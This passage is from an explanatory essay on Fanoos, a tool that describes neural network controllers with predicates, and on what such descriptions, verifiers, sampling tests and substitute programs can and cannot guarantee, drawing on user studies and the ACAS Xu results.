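| Cart velocity low | 2% | 14% |
| First pole's angle low | 1% | 1% |

The first number can't be quite what the description implies. Its unrounded values add up to 98.5%, which by that description would leave at most 1.5% of the volume for overlaps between conditions, but the first condition's two numbers differ by almost 16 percentage points. Fanoos probably divides the overlapping volume among the conditions that share it.

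This answer also suggests that the program follows the pseudocode. The top two conditions cover 61% and 52% of the volume, so they overlap on at least 13% of it. If that overlap includes even one whole box, the filter described in the text would have removed both conditions and kept a condition that joins them with "and", but the answer lists them separately.

Both numbers resemble recall, since they measure how much of the kept volume a condition covers, but not how much of the condition's region the boxes fill. For the five boxes of the small controller, "moving right and right of centre" gets 80% and "moving right and left of centre" gets 20%. These figures correctly indicate which condition matters more, but the user can't tell that the boxes fill all of the first region and only a quarter of the second. Bayani and Mitsch considered a measure of this kind but left it out because calculating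 each condition's volume over the whole input space would take a lot of extra work.

### When no predicate fits

If no predicate fits a box, Fanoos makes a new one, called a box-range predicate, that lists the box's intervals. This predicate covers only the box it came from, so it scores low in both coverings. It stays in the answer only if the other chosen predicates leave one of that box's variables open. Before printing the answer, Fanoos tries to merge the remaining box-range predicates into as few as possible.

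If the library contained only "moving left", no predicate would be true throughout any of the five boxes, so all five would need box-range predicates. Boxes B to E fit together into one square, so the merged answer would be "x from 0 to 1 and v from 0 to 1, or x from −0.5 to 0 and v from 0.5 to 1". This answer is more precise than the one in named predicates, covering 31% of the input space instead of 50%, but a reader has to work out what the numbers mean. With the double pendulum's seven inputs, each box-range predicate would contain seven intervals.

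When the user has asked for a more abstract answer, Fanoos can instead describe the box with all the predicates that are true of it, including the vague ones, to avoid listing numbers. If none are true of it, Fanoos has to use a box-range predicate. In Bayani and Mitsch's tests, requests for more detail, by contrast, added a median of 1.5 box-range predicates for the pendulum and 2 for the processor model.

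### Where the predicates come from

Fanoos can describe a controller only with the predicates in its library. Bayani and Mitsch suggest generating most of them with a program and writing a few by hand for special cases. Users can add their own.

Words like "high" need a threshold, which can be chosen from data. If the threshold is the 90% quantile of recorded speeds, "high" means a speed in the top tenth of the recordings. This is easy to automate and gives the word an exact meaning, but that meaning depends on the recordings. Suppose the small controller's cart mostly moves slowly and the 90% quantile of its velocity is 0.1. Then "high" covers a tenth of the recorded data but 45% of the velocities that Fanoos analyses. Such a mismatch can easily happen in practice, because Bayani and Mitsch extended the pendulum's input ranges beyond the 5% and 95% quantiles of simulated runs to include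 rare situations.

Predicates for signed quantities can also be misread. In the example session, a "low" angle probably means that the pole leans far to one side, but many readers would take it to mean that the pole is almost upright. Fanoos also has predicates such as "low magnitude", which avoid the confusion. Bayani and Mitsch propose showing the exact definition when the user points at a predicate, which seems close to essential if anyone is going to rely on the answer.

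Even with clear definitions, an unsuitable library can spoil an answer in ways that are hard to notice. If the library for the small controller contained only "left of centre" and "right of centre", every box would have a predicate that fits it. The rules in the 2022 paper would then produce the answer "left of centre or right of centre", which is true and covers everything but gives no information about the controller.

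A predicate that fits the controller more closely can produce a worse answer. For example, "v ≥ 0.25" could replace "moving right", since the controller's output exceeds 0.5 only if v is above 0.25. However, "v ≥ 0.25" is not true throughout boxes B and C, where v starts at 0, so those two boxes can only have "right of centre". The answer becomes "right of centre, or v ≥ 0.25 and left of centre", which includes carts that are moving left and covers 69% of the input space, compared with 50% for the answer that used "moving right".

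Smaller boxes don't solve this. With interval bounds, the calculated maximum of u in a square of side h just below v = 0.25 is 0.5 + h over much of the right-hand side, so the search always keeps some of these squares. Tighter bounds from later verifiers would help, as would a library with several thresholds for each variable. A good vocabulary must therefore suit the boxes as well as the controller.

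The controller's inputs also limit what the library can contain. A position or a speed is meaningful by itself, so a short formula can express "fast" or "near the edge". But for a controller that takes camera images as input, nobody knows a short formula over the pixels that means "pedestrian ahead".

Programs can also invent predicates to describe their domain, so experts need to supply fewer of them. *EXPIL* (2024) does this for game-playing agents whose policies are weighted rules such as "jump if the agent is close to the enemy".

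### Describing sampled behaviour instead

Hayes and Shah (2017) used set covering to explain robots before Fanoos did, in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*. They wanted people who work alongside a robot to be able to ask about its policy. They argued that even a co-worker who can read the robot's code may learn little about how the robot will behave, especially if the code contains a statistical model. Their system answers general and targeted questions, and they demonstrated it on hand-written conditional logic, learned tables of values and deep reinforcement learning.

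Hayes and Shah's system differs from Fanoos mainly in what its predicates describe. It observes the robot's behaviour and builds a simpler model from it, a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states. It then uses set covering to find predicates that capture the relevant states of that model, whereas Fanoos finds predicates that cover boxes calculated from the network itself.

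A sampled model can miss behaviour that is rare in the sample. In the small controller, the inputs left of centre that produce u > 0.5 make up about 3% of the input space. Twenty states drawn at random would miss them all about half the time, and the description would then mention only the right-hand side. More samples would help, but a real robot doesn't visit its states at random. If it almost never moves fast on the left, even a long recording may contain no example.

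Bayani and Mitsch object that an explanation learned from samples isn't guaranteed to match the controller. They add that Hayes and Shah's system can't give a different kind of explanation if the user finds the first one unsatisfactory.

They also doubt that it can handle predicates that depend on each other logically. A program that treats "x > 0" and "x > 2" as unrelated true-or-false columns doesn't account for the fact that the second implies the first. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025) gives an example of the unnecessary tests this can cause. The policy chooses one action if x > 2 and another otherwise, but the diagram also tests whether x > 0, which makes no difference to the result. Experts could list such dependencies by hand, though Bayani and Mitsch consider this unrealistic for a large vocabulary. Fanoos doesn't need such a list because its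 solver has the formula behind each predicate and can deduce that x > 2 implies x > 0.

Sampling also has advantages. It needs no access to the network's weights, so it works for controllers that Fanoos can't analyse, and it never produces a box only because the bounds were loose. A Markov decision process also models what happens after each action, while Fanoos analyses only the controller. For a co-worker who wants to know what the robot normally does on the factory floor, a description of the states it visits may be more useful than one that covers every possible input.

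## Changing the level of detail, and whether people understand the result

The buyer of a self-driving car may want to know roughly what it does when a person steps into the road, while an engineer checking the brakes may need exact motor commands. Fanoos therefore lets users ask for a more abstract or less abstract version of any answer. Bayani and Mitsch tested this feature only with simulated users, so the evidence on whether people understand such answers comes from studies of similar explanations.

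### What "more abstract" means

Bayani and Mitsch don't define abstractness. They consider whether a chair is more abstract than its atoms, and leave the question open. In practice, a more abstract answer from Fanoos describes larger boxes. A narrow predicate is rarely true throughout a large box, so the answer has to use broader predicates, and it usually needs fewer of them.

Fanoos can get larger boxes by repeating the search with a larger size limit or by merging the boxes it already has. For the small controller, raising the limit from 1/4 to 1/2 enlarges the region found for u > 0.5 from 31% to 75% of the input space. Boxes normally merge only if they exactly fill a larger box, so merging leaves the region unchanged.

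Merging can also simplify the wording. Suppose the search uses the tighter linear bounds, so at a limit of 1/2 it keeps only the two boxes with v ≥ 0. Without merging, the answer is "moving right and right of centre, or moving right and left of centre". Once the boxes merge, neither "right of centre" nor "left of centre" is true throughout the larger box, so the answer becomes "moving right", which describes the same inputs.

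Finding the best way to merge boxes is NP-hard, so Fanoos merges greedily, with some hand-written rules to speed up the search for matches. The order can affect the answer. Of the five boxes at a limit of 1/4, A, D and E lie side by side at velocities above 0.5, and B and C lie below D and E. There are two ways to reduce them to two boxes:

| Boxes after merging | Answer |
|---|---|
| A; B + C + D + E | Moving right and left of centre, or moving right and right of centre |
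| A + D + E; B + C | Moving right |

In the second case, the box made from A, D and E crosses the centre, so "moving right" is the only predicate true throughout it. That predicate also covers the other box, so Fanoos drops the longer condition.

Fanoos can also merge boxes whose edges almost line up, which means the merged box covers slightly more than the original boxes combined. The result is still an over-approximation, because merging only adds inputs.

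### Responding to a request

Fanoos stores the question, the boxes, its settings and the history of the session in a "state". Each request produces a new state, usually by changing settings such as the size limit and recomputing the boxes. The user can return to an earlier answer and try a different request from there.

Users can also tell Fanoos to leave out a predicate they find unhelpful. An optional feature uses records of past sessions to choose which predicate to leave out. For each predicate in the current answer, it finds the occasions when a user made the same request and the predicate then appeared less often. An occasion counts as a success if the user next stopped or asked for the opposite change, since either may mean the answer had moved far enough. The feature favours predicates with a high success rate and gives a bonus to those with few trials. One weakness of this measure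 is that it also counts a user stopping out of frustration as a success. Bayani and Mitsch didn't use the feature in their tests.

The example Fanoos session includes requests for both more and less detail. The first answer was the list of six conditions for a low torque and a high state value, each with a single predicate. When the user asked for a less abstract version, Fanoos returned 18 conditions. One of them covers 12% of the boxes' volume and combines five predicates: the first pole's angle and its rate of change are near normal levels, the second pole's angle is high, its rate of change is low, and the cart's velocity is low.

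The user then asked when the controller gives a high torque while the first pole is turning slowly. This time the first answer had 32 conditions, and a request for more abstraction reduced them to three:

| Condition | Share of the boxes' volume |
|---|---|
| Second pole not near its target position | 49% |
| Second pole turning fast in either direction | 37% |
| Second pole's angle to the right and state value very low | 24% |

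The longer answer also included the condition about the second pole turning fast, but there it covered only 19%. The percentages refer to the boxes behind each answer, and those boxes change with every new search, so percentages from different answers aren't comparable.

### Tests with simulated users

Bayani and Mitsch tested Fanoos on the seven-input double pendulum controller and the processor model. The pendulum's library has 62 predicates about inputs, 12 about outputs and 4 about both. The processor model is a polynomial of degree three rather than a neural network. It predicts three measures of computer activity from five others, such as free memory. Its library has 33 predicates about inputs, 19 about outputs and 8 about both.

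A program played the part of the user in more than 130 sessions. It asked random questions with up to four "or" clauses, each containing up to four predicates, and then made one request in each direction. Sessions that began with large boxes (a size limit of 0.25 or 0.2) asked for less abstraction first, and sessions that began with smaller ones (0.125 or 0.1) asked for more. The median changes were:

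| Change in the answer | Processor, less abstract | Processor, more abstract | Pendulum, less abstract | Pendulum, more abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of boxes | +8,417.5 | −8,678 | +2 | −16 |
| Total volume of the boxes, in % of the input space | −3 | +3 | −16.8 | +16.6 |
| Conditions joined by "or" | +7 | −7.5 | +2 | −2.5 |
| Conditions with several predicates | +1 | −2 | +0.5 | −2.5 |
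| Different named predicates | +1 | −1 | +1 | −4.5 |

The answers became longer or shorter as requested. But the changes in the boxes mainly confirm that the program works, because Fanoos carries out a request by changing the boxes. The columns are nearly symmetric partly because each session included a request for one change and then a request for its opposite.

More abstract answers are less precise, as the volume row indicates. For the pendulum, asking for a more abstract answer enlarged the region by a median of about 17% of the whole input space. For a "when do you" question, most of the added inputs are probably ones that the finer search had ruled out.

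Some of the pendulum figures are hard to reconcile. Requests for less abstraction added a median of only two boxes, yet the boxes' combined side lengths rose by a median of 583. Each box has seven sides, each at most 1 long, and the boxes were getting smaller, so that rise would require more than 80 extra boxes. Medians of different measures don't have to match, but with a gap this large, the pendulum results are better evidence for the direction of the changes than for their size.

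The tests also measured how much of an answer's wording stayed the same after a request for more or less detail. For the pendulum, a median of 5.6% of the predicates used in either answer appeared in both. Bayani and Mitsch take this as a sign that Fanoos changes its vocabulary instead of just adding or removing words. However, this could frustrate a user who wants more detail about one condition, because that condition may be missing from the new answer.

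To compare the answers with a human idea of abstractness, they labelled every predicate "more abstract" or "less abstract" and hid the labels from Fanoos. Fifteen of the pendulum's 78 predicates and 20 of the processor model's 60 were labelled "more abstract". Longer answers contain more predicates of both kinds, so the share of each kind is more informative than the count. When the program requested more abstraction, the share of "more abstract" predicates rose by a median of 77 percentage points for the pendulum but only 1.4 points for the processor model. The median change in the share of "less abstract" predicates was zero for both systems, whether the request was for more or less abstraction.

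Bayani and Mitsch advise caution about these labels, because how abstract a description is may not follow from how abstract its parts are. They still see "solid support" in the results for the idea that Fanoos recovers elements of a human notion of abstractness. That claim seems too strong, since no people took part in the sessions and nobody judged whether the new answers were more abstract or easier to understand.

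### Applying a description to one situation

Researchers often use the length of a formula as a stand-in for how easy it is to understand. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, count a formula in disjunctive normal form as interpretable if its clauses and those of its negation stay below a fixed length. They include the negation because a user may also want to know why the answer was "no". This excludes some formulas with short clauses, since the negation can need longer ones. In "A and B, or C and D, or E and F", each clause has two conditions, but a clause of the negation needs three, because it has to rule out all three pairs.

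The length of an explanation does seem to affect how well people understand it. Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, measured how quickly, accurately and confidently people understood logical explanations of an agent's actions in highway driving, emergency triage and the game of chopsticks. The size of the formula, the subject and the use of negated connectives all had a significant effect. The formal properties that researchers usually associate with interpretability predicted comprehension poorly. The effect of formula size gives some support for shortening answers, as Fanoos does.

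*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) is the study closest to Fanoos. It extends Hayes and Shah's method to teams of robots, using predicates to answer "when", "why not" and "what" questions, and adds a filter that uses knowledge of the task to select the relevant robots and predicates. For example, a flying robot can rescue a victim only with a ground robot's help. Without the filter, the explanation of when it does so included whether a ground robot had detected a fire or an obstacle, but not that the rescue needs two robots.

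The 116 participants read such explanations and answered questions about what the robots would do on a given map. They got an average of 5.2 out of 6 questions right with the filtered explanations and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones. So people can apply a short description in predicates to a single situation if the description contains the right information. The study had no group that answered without an explanation, so it doesn't measure how much the explanations helped overall. Fanoos has no comparable filter, and its answers can mention details that make no difference, like the cart's position in the unmerged answer for the small controller.

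People's ratings are a poor guide to how well they understand. Boggess and colleagues also compared charts of the robots' tasks with animations. Participants answered 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with the charts and 0.9 with the animations, but rated the charts significantly higher on only one of seven measures. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a similar result from a study with 20 participants. The summaries it introduces helped participants answer questions about how agents coordinate, but participants showed only a limited preference for them.

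### Checking every situation

To approve a controller, a reader has to decide whether its description allows anything bad to happen in any situation, which is harder than applying the description to one map. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested whether people can do this with signal temporal logic, which adds time to predicates, as in "z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491". They had found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed that temporal logic makes systems interpretable or transparent, none of which had tested the claim on people.

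Of the 62 participants, 13 were familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. A case consisted of a starting position and a set of rules for the blue team's plans. The participant had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some could lose, or no plan could follow the rules.

The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The rules guaranteed a win in half of the 60 cases in the pool, so always answering that a win was guaranteed would have scored about 50%. Participants were biased towards approving the rules, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety check. They usually recognised when the rules guaranteed a win, but they were usually wrong when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning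 plan.

Translating the formulas into indented English or decision trees made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English. The complexity of the rules had no significant effect either, which seems to conflict with Booth and colleagues' result. But participants tended to make slightly more errors on complex rules, and Siu and colleagues think stronger factors may have hidden the effect. Experience with formal methods helped a little, but experienced participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

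Siu and colleagues tested people who were new to the task, and paid them for correct answers without penalising mistakes. For reasons like these, the researchers don't apply their figures directly to checking real robots. Participants could plausibly do better with more practice.

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people check rules more carefully. Their 55 participants could answer only that the rules always lead to a win or that they can lead to a loss. Two of the three groups had to draw paths before answering, either three winning paths to approve the rules or one losing path to reject them. For one of these groups, software also checked that the paths followed the rules.

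| Group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly from one another. One likely reason is that three winning paths don't show that every path wins. These scores aren't evidence of progress since the first study, because that study offered three options instead of two and used different rules.

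Fanoos's answers don't involve time, so they may be easier to check than these rules, but looking for a dangerous exception still means searching through every case. For example, "right of centre, or moving right and left of centre" includes a cart that is moving left, because "right of centre" puts no limit on the velocity. A reader could easily miss this. A user worried about a particular danger should therefore ask Fanoos about it directly, for example "what are the circumstances in which you are moving left and u is above 0.5?". If no box passes the search, Fanoos reports that no such situation exists.

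People without training in logic can learn to ask precise questions. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, an interface that translates users' questions about an agent's behaviour into temporal logic. Participants expressed behaviours as formal queries and understood the results well, although many needed some time to get used to the system.

Siu and colleagues also recommend showing people examples of the behaviour next to the logical description. Fanoos could do this by picking a point from each box, but it would have to run the controller on the point first, because some boxes contain no valid example.

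## What such an explanation guarantees

A reader can understand every word of an answer from Fanoos and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose a user asks when the small controller's output u exceeds 0.5, and the answer is "moving right". The argument behind this answer has two premises:

1. Every input that produces the behaviour lies in one of the kept boxes. Fanoos discards a box only if nothing in its output box satisfies the question, and the output box contains everything the network can return for that input box.
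2. Every point in the kept boxes satisfies the description. The solver checks each predicate on the whole box, and Fanoos removes a condition only if the remaining ones still cover its boxes.

If B is the set of inputs that produce the behaviour, K is the region covered by the kept boxes and D is the region described by the answer, then B ⊆ K ⊆ D. So whenever u exceeds 0.5, the cart is moving right, which means that u never exceeds 0.5 when the cart is moving left. The second statement is often more useful because it rules out the behaviour in a whole region.

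"Moving right" is a necessary condition for u > 0.5, meaning that the behaviour never occurs without it. It is not a sufficient condition, because the cart can move right without the behaviour occurring. At x = −1 and v = 0.2, for example, the cart is moving right, but both units are off and u is 0.

If Fanoos answers the question "when does the car brake hard?" with "when a pedestrian is ahead", it means only that the car never brakes hard unless a pedestrian is ahead. A car that never brakes hard would also satisfy this answer. The answer is easy to misread because most people would take the same reply from a driver as a promise to brake hard for pedestrians. Printing "only when" in front of each answer would prevent some of these misunderstandings.

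The answer to a "what do you do when" question gives a guarantee in the other direction, from the situation to the response. If the answer to "what do you do when a pedestrian is ahead?" is "brake hard or brake gently", then the controller always does one of the two in that situation. But one of the two may never occur, because loose bounds can add responses that the network never gives. For the small controller, interval bounds on the two boxes with v ≤ 0 show that u is at most 1 when the cart is moving left, although its true maximum there is 0.

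A user can also get a sufficient condition by asking when the controller does *not* show the behaviour. Every input outside that answer must produce the behaviour, although the answer may cover every input. Other methods compute sufficient conditions directly.

### True but uninformative answers

"The cart is somewhere on the track" is also a necessary condition for u > 0.5, but it is true of every input, so it gives no information about the controller. To judge a description, a user needs to know how much of the behaviour it includes and how much of the region it describes produces the behaviour. For the small controller, both can be calculated exactly. The input space has an area of 4, and the inputs with u > 0.5 have an area of 0.84.

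| Description | Area | Share of the behaviour it includes | Share of its area that produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on the track | 4 | 100% | 21% |
| Moving right | 2 | 100% | 42% |
| Moving fast to the right and left of centre, or moving right and right of centre | 1.5 | 100% | 56% |
| v > 0.25 and x + v > 0.5 | 0.84 | 100% | 100% |
| v > 0.5 and right of centre | 0.5 | 59% | 100% |

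The first four descriptions are necessary conditions, and the last two are sufficient. Soundness, in the sense used above, guarantees only the 100% in the third column.

The scores Fanoos prints are similar to the third column, so "moving right" and "anywhere on the track" would both get 100%. Fanoos omits the last column, which Bayani and Mitsch call specificity, because of the extra work. They suggest approximating the volumes it requires, possibly once in advance, since the volumes depend on the library, not the question.

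One could estimate the last column with less computation by drawing 1,000 random inputs that satisfy the description, running the controller on them and counting how often it shows the behaviour. For "moving right", the result would be about 42%, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. A thousand runs of a small network take very little time, so there seems to be no good reason to leave this number out of an answer.

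Researchers who compute preimages without putting them into words already report such measures. Kotha and colleagues divide the volume of their over-approximation by the volume of the true preimage, so a ratio of 1 would be a perfect match. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) uses the same ratio for regions inside the preimage, where it is at most 1. In tests on controllers trained by reinforcement learning, *PREMAP* (2024) set a target of 1.25 for over-approximations and reached it in every configuration.

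By this measure, "moving right" scores 2.37. The five boxes used for the answer have a total area of 1.25, which is 1.48 times the true area, and describing them in words multiplies that ratio by 1.6. So in this example, the vocabulary adds more error than the boxes do, and a better verifier would remove only part of the total error.

### What the argument assumes

The guarantee applies only to inputs inside the box that Fanoos searches. For the double pendulum, this box limits the first pole's angle to between −0.2 and 0.2 radians and the second's to between −0.04 and 0.04, or about 2.3 degrees either way. The answers don't cover what the controller will do if the second pole's angle reaches 3 degrees. For the processor model, Bayani and Mitsch limited each of the five inputs to the range between the 5% and 95% quantiles of the data. Each range can leave out a tenth of the records, so up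 to half of them could fall outside the box.

The box also contains inputs that can't occur. One of the pendulum's seven inputs is the horizontal position of the second pole's end relative to the cart. With rigid poles, the two angles determine this position, so almost every point in the box combines physically incompatible values. The answers are still true, because they cover the possible inputs as well as the impossible ones, but including the impossible ones makes them less informative. It also means "46% of the volume" isn't 46% of the situations the pendulum could be in.

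The argument holds only if each predicate's formula matches what the reader thinks the predicate means. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes a related problem, the "embedding gap". People specify requirements in real quantities, such as speeds in metres per second, while verifiers prove facts about the numbers that enter the network, which are often rescaled. A proof about the network's inputs becomes a proof about speeds only if someone states the conversion and reasons about it correctly. Bayani and Mitsch deal with part of this by including the conversion in the model they analyse, so users of Fanoos can ask about angles even though the pendulum network receives sines and cosines.

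The conversion itself sometimes causes problems. The ACAS Xu networks receive the direction of the other aircraft as an angle between −π and π, so an aircraft directly behind can appear at either end of the range, and a predicate for "directly behind" has to include both. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, describe a simulated near-collision in which the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the end, just as the angle jumped from one end of its range to the other. They consider the jump a likely cause.

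The guarantee also assumes correct sensors, because v is the measured speed, not the real one. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1, the answer "moving right" guarantees only that the real speed is at least −0.1 when u exceeds 0.5, so the cart could be moving slowly to the left. A looser description can be safer. The controller produces u > 0.5 only when the measured speed is above 0.25, so "moving right" remains true of the real cart as long as the error is below 0.25, whereas the exact description, "v > 0.25 and x + v > 0.5", can become false with any error.

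Merging boxes with a tolerance is less of a concern because it only adds inputs and both premises still hold. A bug that removed inputs would be much worse. For example, the filter described in the text of the 2022 paper can delete the only condition that describes a box, which would break the second premise.

### Rounding

The usual proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation, so the final result can depend on the order of the operations. For example, in double precision with rounding towards −∞, working from left to right gives 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0 but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in an order that changes from run to run, so the same network can return slightly different outputs for the same input.

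Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can correctly bound the outputs of the real-number version of a network and still fail to bound those of the deployed version. The deployed network rounds as it runs, so the problem remains even if the verifier accounts for rounding in its own calculations, as many do, or uses exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues also constructed networks that behave very differently depending on how the computer carries out the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested failed to detect this in at least some cases.

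The differences are usually tiny in networks that nobody has tampered with, but they matter near a threshold. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the 2025 verification competition twice, once with a tolerance of 0.000001.

Interval arithmetic, which Fanoos uses, gives valid bounds on the deployed network if the deployed program always performs its operations in the same order and the interval calculation uses the same order, precision and rounding rules as the program. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) mentions another option: translating the network into C and applying a program verifier that accounts for rounding. Most verifiers that check whether small input changes can alter a network's decision still assume exact arithmetic.

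A simpler precaution is to leave a margin. If the deployed output never differs from the exact one by more than δ, a user who cares about outputs above 0.5 can ask about outputs above 0.5 − δ. The answer will then include every case in which the deployed controller's output exceeds 0.5. The user needs a reliable value for δ, but overestimating it does little harm, since the answers are usually much less precise than δ.

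### What samples can support

The first premise does not hold for "usually" questions, because Fanoos relies on random points to answer them and can drop a box that contains real cases. Fanoos is meant to ignore sets of inputs that have no volume, but it can also miss small sets that do have volume.

This can easily happen in the box with x ≤ 0 and v ≥ 0, where the controller produces u > 0.5 in an eighth of the box. If Fanoos drew ten random inputs from the box, all ten would miss that part with probability 0.875¹⁰, or about 26%. Fanoos would then drop the box, and the answer could leave out everything left of centre. With 50 samples, the probability of missing the part falls to about 0.1%, but it would still be about 95% if the part filled only a thousandth of the box.

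The meaning of "usually" also depends on how the samples are distributed. Fanoos samples uniformly, so a region's weight depends on its volume, not on how often the system enters it. Bayani and Mitsch note that uniform sampling gives a fuller picture of what the controller could do, and that users could supply a typical distribution instead. The choice can change the answer. The small controller produces u > 0.5 for 21% of uniformly drawn inputs, but never does so if its cart never moves faster than 0.25 in practice.

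Samples can still support a precise statement about how often something happens. Suppose a tester draws n independent inputs from a fixed distribution and finds no violation of some rule. If the probability of a violation per input is p, then n clean samples occur with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were 3/n or higher, a clean result would occur at most 5% of the time. So the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. For instance, 300 clean samples support a rate below 1%, and 3 million support a rate below one in a million.

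This statement applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled from, and only if the samples are independent. Consecutive readings from one drive are not independent, so a thousand readings from a car waiting at a traffic light provide little more evidence than one. A low failure rate per decision can also still mean frequent failures. If a controller acts ten times per second and fails on one input in a million, it fails about once every 28 hours of operation on average, assuming that the inputs it meets follow the tested distribution. Finding the probability that a whole run ends badly also requires a model of the environment.

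Bak and Tran show what sampling can miss. They simulated encounters between an aircraft using the ACAS Xu networks and another aircraft flying straight, with random starting positions and speeds. When the two aircraft started at different altitudes and were closing the gap, a batch of 1.5 million simulations contained 0.07 near-collisions on average, so most batches would contain none. A tester who saw no near-collisions in a batch could correctly claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below two in a million. But Bak and Tran's method, which works backwards from collisions instead of sampling, usually found a near-collision in under a minute.

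The cases their simulations did find were also unrepresentative. In 150 million simulations of this kind, the aircraft using ACAS Xu never flew faster than 343 feet per second in a near-collision. The backward search found a near-collision at 964 feet per second. Someone who relied on the simulations could have concluded that only slow aircraft are at risk.

Some newer methods use sampling to map whole regions. Marzari and colleagues report that one of them, RF-ProVe, covered 90.1% of the preimage in 66 seconds on the formation task, while PREMAP took 656 seconds to cover 78.7%. But PREMAP's results are sound, while RF-ProVe gives only probabilistic guarantees and had a reported error of 0.3%. Giving up soundness for speed makes sense for someone looking for places to collect more training data, but it may not for someone who needs to know that a particular dangerous input is outside the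 region.

### Proofs about a substitute program

Replacing the network with a program is another way to get a controller that people can read and verify. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) did this for a simulated racing car. They trained a network to drive, then searched for a short program that imitates it. A template limited the search to programs that switch between standard control formulas. The search also had to find the conditions for switching.

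The search compares the program's actions with the network's on a list of recorded situations, then looks for a similar program whose actions differ less from the network's in total. A program that is slightly wrong can drive the car into situations the network never encounters, such as heading for a wall. So Verma and colleagues repeatedly let the current program drive, recorded the situations it got into, and added those situations to the list, along with the network's actions in them. When they skipped this step, the search reached its twelve-hour limit without finding a program that could finish a lap.

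The resulting program for acceleration fits in three lines and reads only two of the 29 sensors. Its target engine speed is slightly higher when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track. Verma and colleagues used ordinary program verification tools to prove, for example, that if the last few engine speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. They proved a similar limit for a steering program.

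These are proofs about the program, which behaves quite differently from the network it imitates:

| | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time on the easier training track | 54.3 seconds | 61.6 seconds |
| Lap time on the harder training track | 109.7 seconds | 158.9 seconds |
| Standard deviation of steering, easier track | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Result on E-Road, a track not used in training | Crashed after 1,902 metres | Finished |
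| Distance driven before crashing with two sensors failing half the time, easier track | 21 metres | 1,976 metres |

The proofs are about the program, so they apply to the deployed controller only if the program drives the car. The program laps more slowly than the network but is safer in some ways, since it finished on all four unfamiliar tracks and the network crashed on every one. If the network drives and the program serves only as an explanation, a reader who learned from the program that the steering is smooth would be badly misled about the network.

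A proof about the program can carry over to the network if someone also bounds the difference between their outputs. Suppose the program's output never exceeds 0.3 in some region, and the network's output never differs from it by more than 0.1 there. Then the network's output never exceeds 0.4 there. The bound on the difference has to hold at every point in the region, so checking recorded situations isn't enough, and proving it requires analysing the network itself. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* mentions verifiers that bound such differences between a network and a compressed copy of it.

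Later work has extended the idea of a substitute. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) describes VIPER, which extracts decision trees from a trained policy and verifies properties of the trees. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2019 method that looks for a program that is close to the network's policy and keeps the system out of unsafe states. Other researchers in the survey use equations instead of programs. In all these cases, a proof about the substitute is useful mainly if the substitute runs in place of the network.

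*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs for scheduling factory jobs, argues that programs can offer formal proofs where networks usually can't. The claim about networks is no longer true of small ones. In the annual verification competition, α,β-CROWN has settled all twelve queries about small networks over the whole state space of a control system. A proof would probably still be difficult for a larger controller, such as Verma and colleagues' racing network, over the full range of its 29 sensors. That network has three layers of 600 units each and therefore at least 720,000 weights, compared with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters for the networks in those twelve queries.

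### A true rule and an unsafe car

Even a proof about the deployed network, with exact predicates and perfect sensors, concerns only one decision at a time. For example, a verifier might prove that a car's controller always brakes at 5 m/s² when the car is within 5 metres of an obstacle, and the brakes might deliver exactly the requested deceleration.

If the car reaches the 5-metre mark at 10 m/s, its speed at the obstacle is given by

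speed² = 10² − 2 × 5 × 5 = 50,

which is about 7 m/s. The controller follows its rule perfectly and the car still crashes. Stopping from 10 m/s would take 10 metres, so the rule prevents a collision only if the car arrives at about 7 m/s or less. Whether it does so depends on what the controller does further away, which the rule doesn't mention.

The timing of the decisions makes things worse. If the controller reads its sensors ten times per second, the car may be just outside the 5-metre mark at one reading and a metre closer at the next. It then has only 4 metres left to brake and hits the obstacle at 7.7 m/s.

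A better rule would take the speed into account, for example by braking whenever the remaining distance is at most the stopping distance, speed²/10, plus the distance the car covers between two readings. But this rule assumes that braking slows the car by 5 m/s². On ice, the controller could issue the same command and the car would slide. Bayani and Mitsch make this point about Fanoos, which may correctly report that a car's controller "attempts a hard-stop" even if the car doesn't stop. Proving that the car never crashes requires a model of its motion and usually an invariant, meaning a set of safe states that the car can't leave once inside.

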